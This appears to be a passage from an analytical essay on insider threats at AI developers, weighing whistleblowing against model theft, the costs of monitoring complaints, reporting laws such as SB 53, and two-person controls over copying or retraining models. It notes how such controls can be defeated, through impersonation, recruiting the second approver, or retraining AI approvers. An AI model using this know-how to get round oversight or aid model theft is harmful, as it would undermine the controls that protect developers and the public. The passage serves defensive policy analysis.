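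Secrecy is a less reliable warning sign than attempts to remove controls, because whistleblowers often need secrecy too. An engineer who privately warns a regulator has a grievance, may have privileged access, and is hiding something from her managers. But she wants more people to scrutinise the company, which someone planning a seizure would try to prevent. What she discloses also matters, because a description of a safety problem helps the regulator do its job, while a copy of the model would create a new risk.

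### Why open dissent can be reassuring

Someone who plans to take a model has good reason not to draw attention to herself by signing a letter. African coup plotters likewise keep quiet, while mutineers block roads and talk to journalists. Among the saboteurs, 58 per cent had told someone about their negative feelings, their grievance or their wish to do harm. Only 39 per cent of that group, or about 23 per cent of all the saboteurs, had told the organisation or person they later attacked.

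Open dissent also gives boards, regulators and the public information that executives may prefer to withhold. When two Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of Jacob Coxon's account in September 2026, outsiders learned that others shared some of his concerns. If staff who had argued openly for years suddenly stopped, the company might have dealt with their complaints, or they might have become afraid to speak.

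People who dissent openly may also be planning something in secret. Portugal's government could not have predicted the coup from the petitions that army captains signed in 1973. Some of the captains' leaders later planned to make demands the government could not meet. That plan would have been a better warning, but they kept it to themselves.

### What monitoring complaints would cost

A company that treated complaints as a sign of danger could lose some of its best warnings. In 71 per cent of the sabotage cases, people other than security staff detected the attack. In 31 per cent, someone else, most often a co-worker, knew about the saboteur's plans or activities. Shaw and Sellers note that people already hesitate to report a colleague because they fear ruining the colleague's career or suffering retaliation. They would have more reason to hesitate if the company also punished people who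 were merely unhappy.

Monitoring can also create grievances. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* argues that employees may react badly to limits on their freedom and privacy, and that heavy reliance on controls can destroy their goodwill. If the company in the example above treated all 1,500 aggrieved employees as suspects, and this turned one in 1,000 of them against it, it would create one or two new enemies while looking for one.

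Security staff may also treat whistleblowing as an attack. Shaw and Sellers include Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in their list of hostile acts, alongside spying for foreign powers and mass shootings. People disagree about whether Snowden was right, but a company that uses such a broad category can label a disclosure hostile without asking whether it exposed wrongdoing.

The most serious drawback is that leaders could use the monitoring to remove people who object to their plans. In the earlier example, five of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to help an executive misuse a model or would report him. A list of staff who complain about safety would help him find those five. He could then move them to other projects and say it was for security, and their colleagues might believe him.

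Outsiders would find it hard to tell retaliation against staff from a genuine security measure, just as they cannot judge OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety staff in 2026. An independent body with access to the evidence would protect staff from false accusations and the company from false claims of retaliation.

### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

The law can protect employees who report a danger, but this helps only if someone decides to speak, and the protection is hard to enforce when the company gives another reason for firing them. The law can also require the company itself to report the danger, whether or not any employee does.

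California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text on internal use.

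The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with insiders more directly. Companies that sign it must protect their models against insider threats and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. The code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under all of these rules, the company writes the report. An executive who hid his misuse of a model from the staff writing the report would also hide it from the regulator. Employees may be the only people who know that a report is wrong, so reporting duties don't replace whistleblowers.

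Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send the details of their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a published account could help someone get round them. This is sensible, but most staff then couldn't check whether the account was true. A regulator could deal with this by questioning some staff privately.

### Would better treatment of staff help?

Companies could also try to reduce grievances without identifying suspects. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT, studied this in a 2016 report on perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

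The institute first rated three cases of insider harm on a scale from −2 to +2. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, job engagement in two, and relations with colleagues in one. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the insider was disgruntled, so they were likely to find that he felt unsupported.

They then surveyed members of a group of insider-risk professionals and received usable answers from one person at each of 23 organisations. Organisations with more perceived support had less theft and sabotage. For each extra point of support on a five-point scale, misbehaviour was about one point lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 2.71 points. For each extra point of perceived fairness, it was about a third of a point lower.

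However, the same person estimated both how supported colleagues felt and how often they misbehaved. Someone who liked the employer might have given favourable answers to both questions. Theft could also have led managers to tighten controls, which would have made staff feel less supported. The institute said it could not generalise from its sample or tell whether the relationship was causal. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* later cited the survey without these warnings and called the wider evidence convincing enough for companies to act on now.

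Even if the relationship is causal, it may not apply to the disputes at AI companies. Flexible hours and considerate managers might have helped some of the saboteurs, but they wouldn't satisfy a researcher who thinks her company is building something that could kill everyone. She is more likely to care whether anyone who can change the plan will listen to her. The institute's measure of fairness is more relevant to this concern, because it includes whether employees have a say in decisions and can appeal them.

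Keeney and colleagues recommend formal procedures for complaints, but they did not test whether such procedures prevent sabotage. A procedure does little good if nobody acts on what staff report. One saboteur had told his managers about a weakness in the company's systems. They did nothing, and he used the weakness to attack the company after it dismissed him. Complaints about executives also need to go to someone the executives don't control, such as an independent director or a regulator.

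### Consultation and promises

Consulting staff before a restructuring could reveal objections while the company can still change its plans, but it would also warn anyone who wanted to act before losing access, as Burkina Faso's presidential guard did in 2015. In 26 per cent of the sabotage cases, the employer had failed to disable a former employee's access, so Keeney and colleagues recommend ending access immediately upon dismissal. An abrupt dismissal can humiliate people and give them a reason for revenge, but a company can end access at once and still explain its decision politely and allow an appeal.

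Staff may not believe what a company tells them in a consultation if it can change its mind afterwards. Google's employees could not enforce its ban on weapons work, whereas two attorneys general had legal powers over OpenAI's restructuring. SB 53 also makes promises binding by requiring developers to follow the plan they publish. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can keep it vague.

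### Access that no one person controls

The most reliable response is to make sure that nobody can copy or retrain a powerful model alone. This guards against ambitious staff as well as aggrieved ones, and it doesn't require guessing what anyone is thinking. Keeney and colleagues recommend such a rule for critical changes to computer systems. It might have stopped an administrator who put all his company's software on one server and took the only backups.

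Suppose 200 people can copy a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal it. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18 per cent. If a second person, chosen at random from the same group, has to approve every copy, a thief succeeds only if that person is willing too. If each thief tries once, the chance of a theft falls to about 0.02 per cent.

The real benefit would be smaller, because thieves can deceive, recruit or impersonate the second person. A third of the saboteurs used someone else's username and password, and a two-person rule doesn't work if one person can log in as both.

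Companies can also divide up what each person knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes this the central principle for protecting the discoveries behind AI models, and acknowledges that its strictest measures, such as isolated facilities and intensive vetting, would be a major burden. Dividing up knowledge limits what one employee can steal, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if an executive misuses a model. So at least one person outside the project needs to be able to see how its members use the model.

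An executive who can appoint, promote and dismiss both approvers may in practice control both approvals. To prevent this, one approver could report to the board or to an outside evaluator. The same problem arises if AI systems do the approving and the executive can have them retrained.
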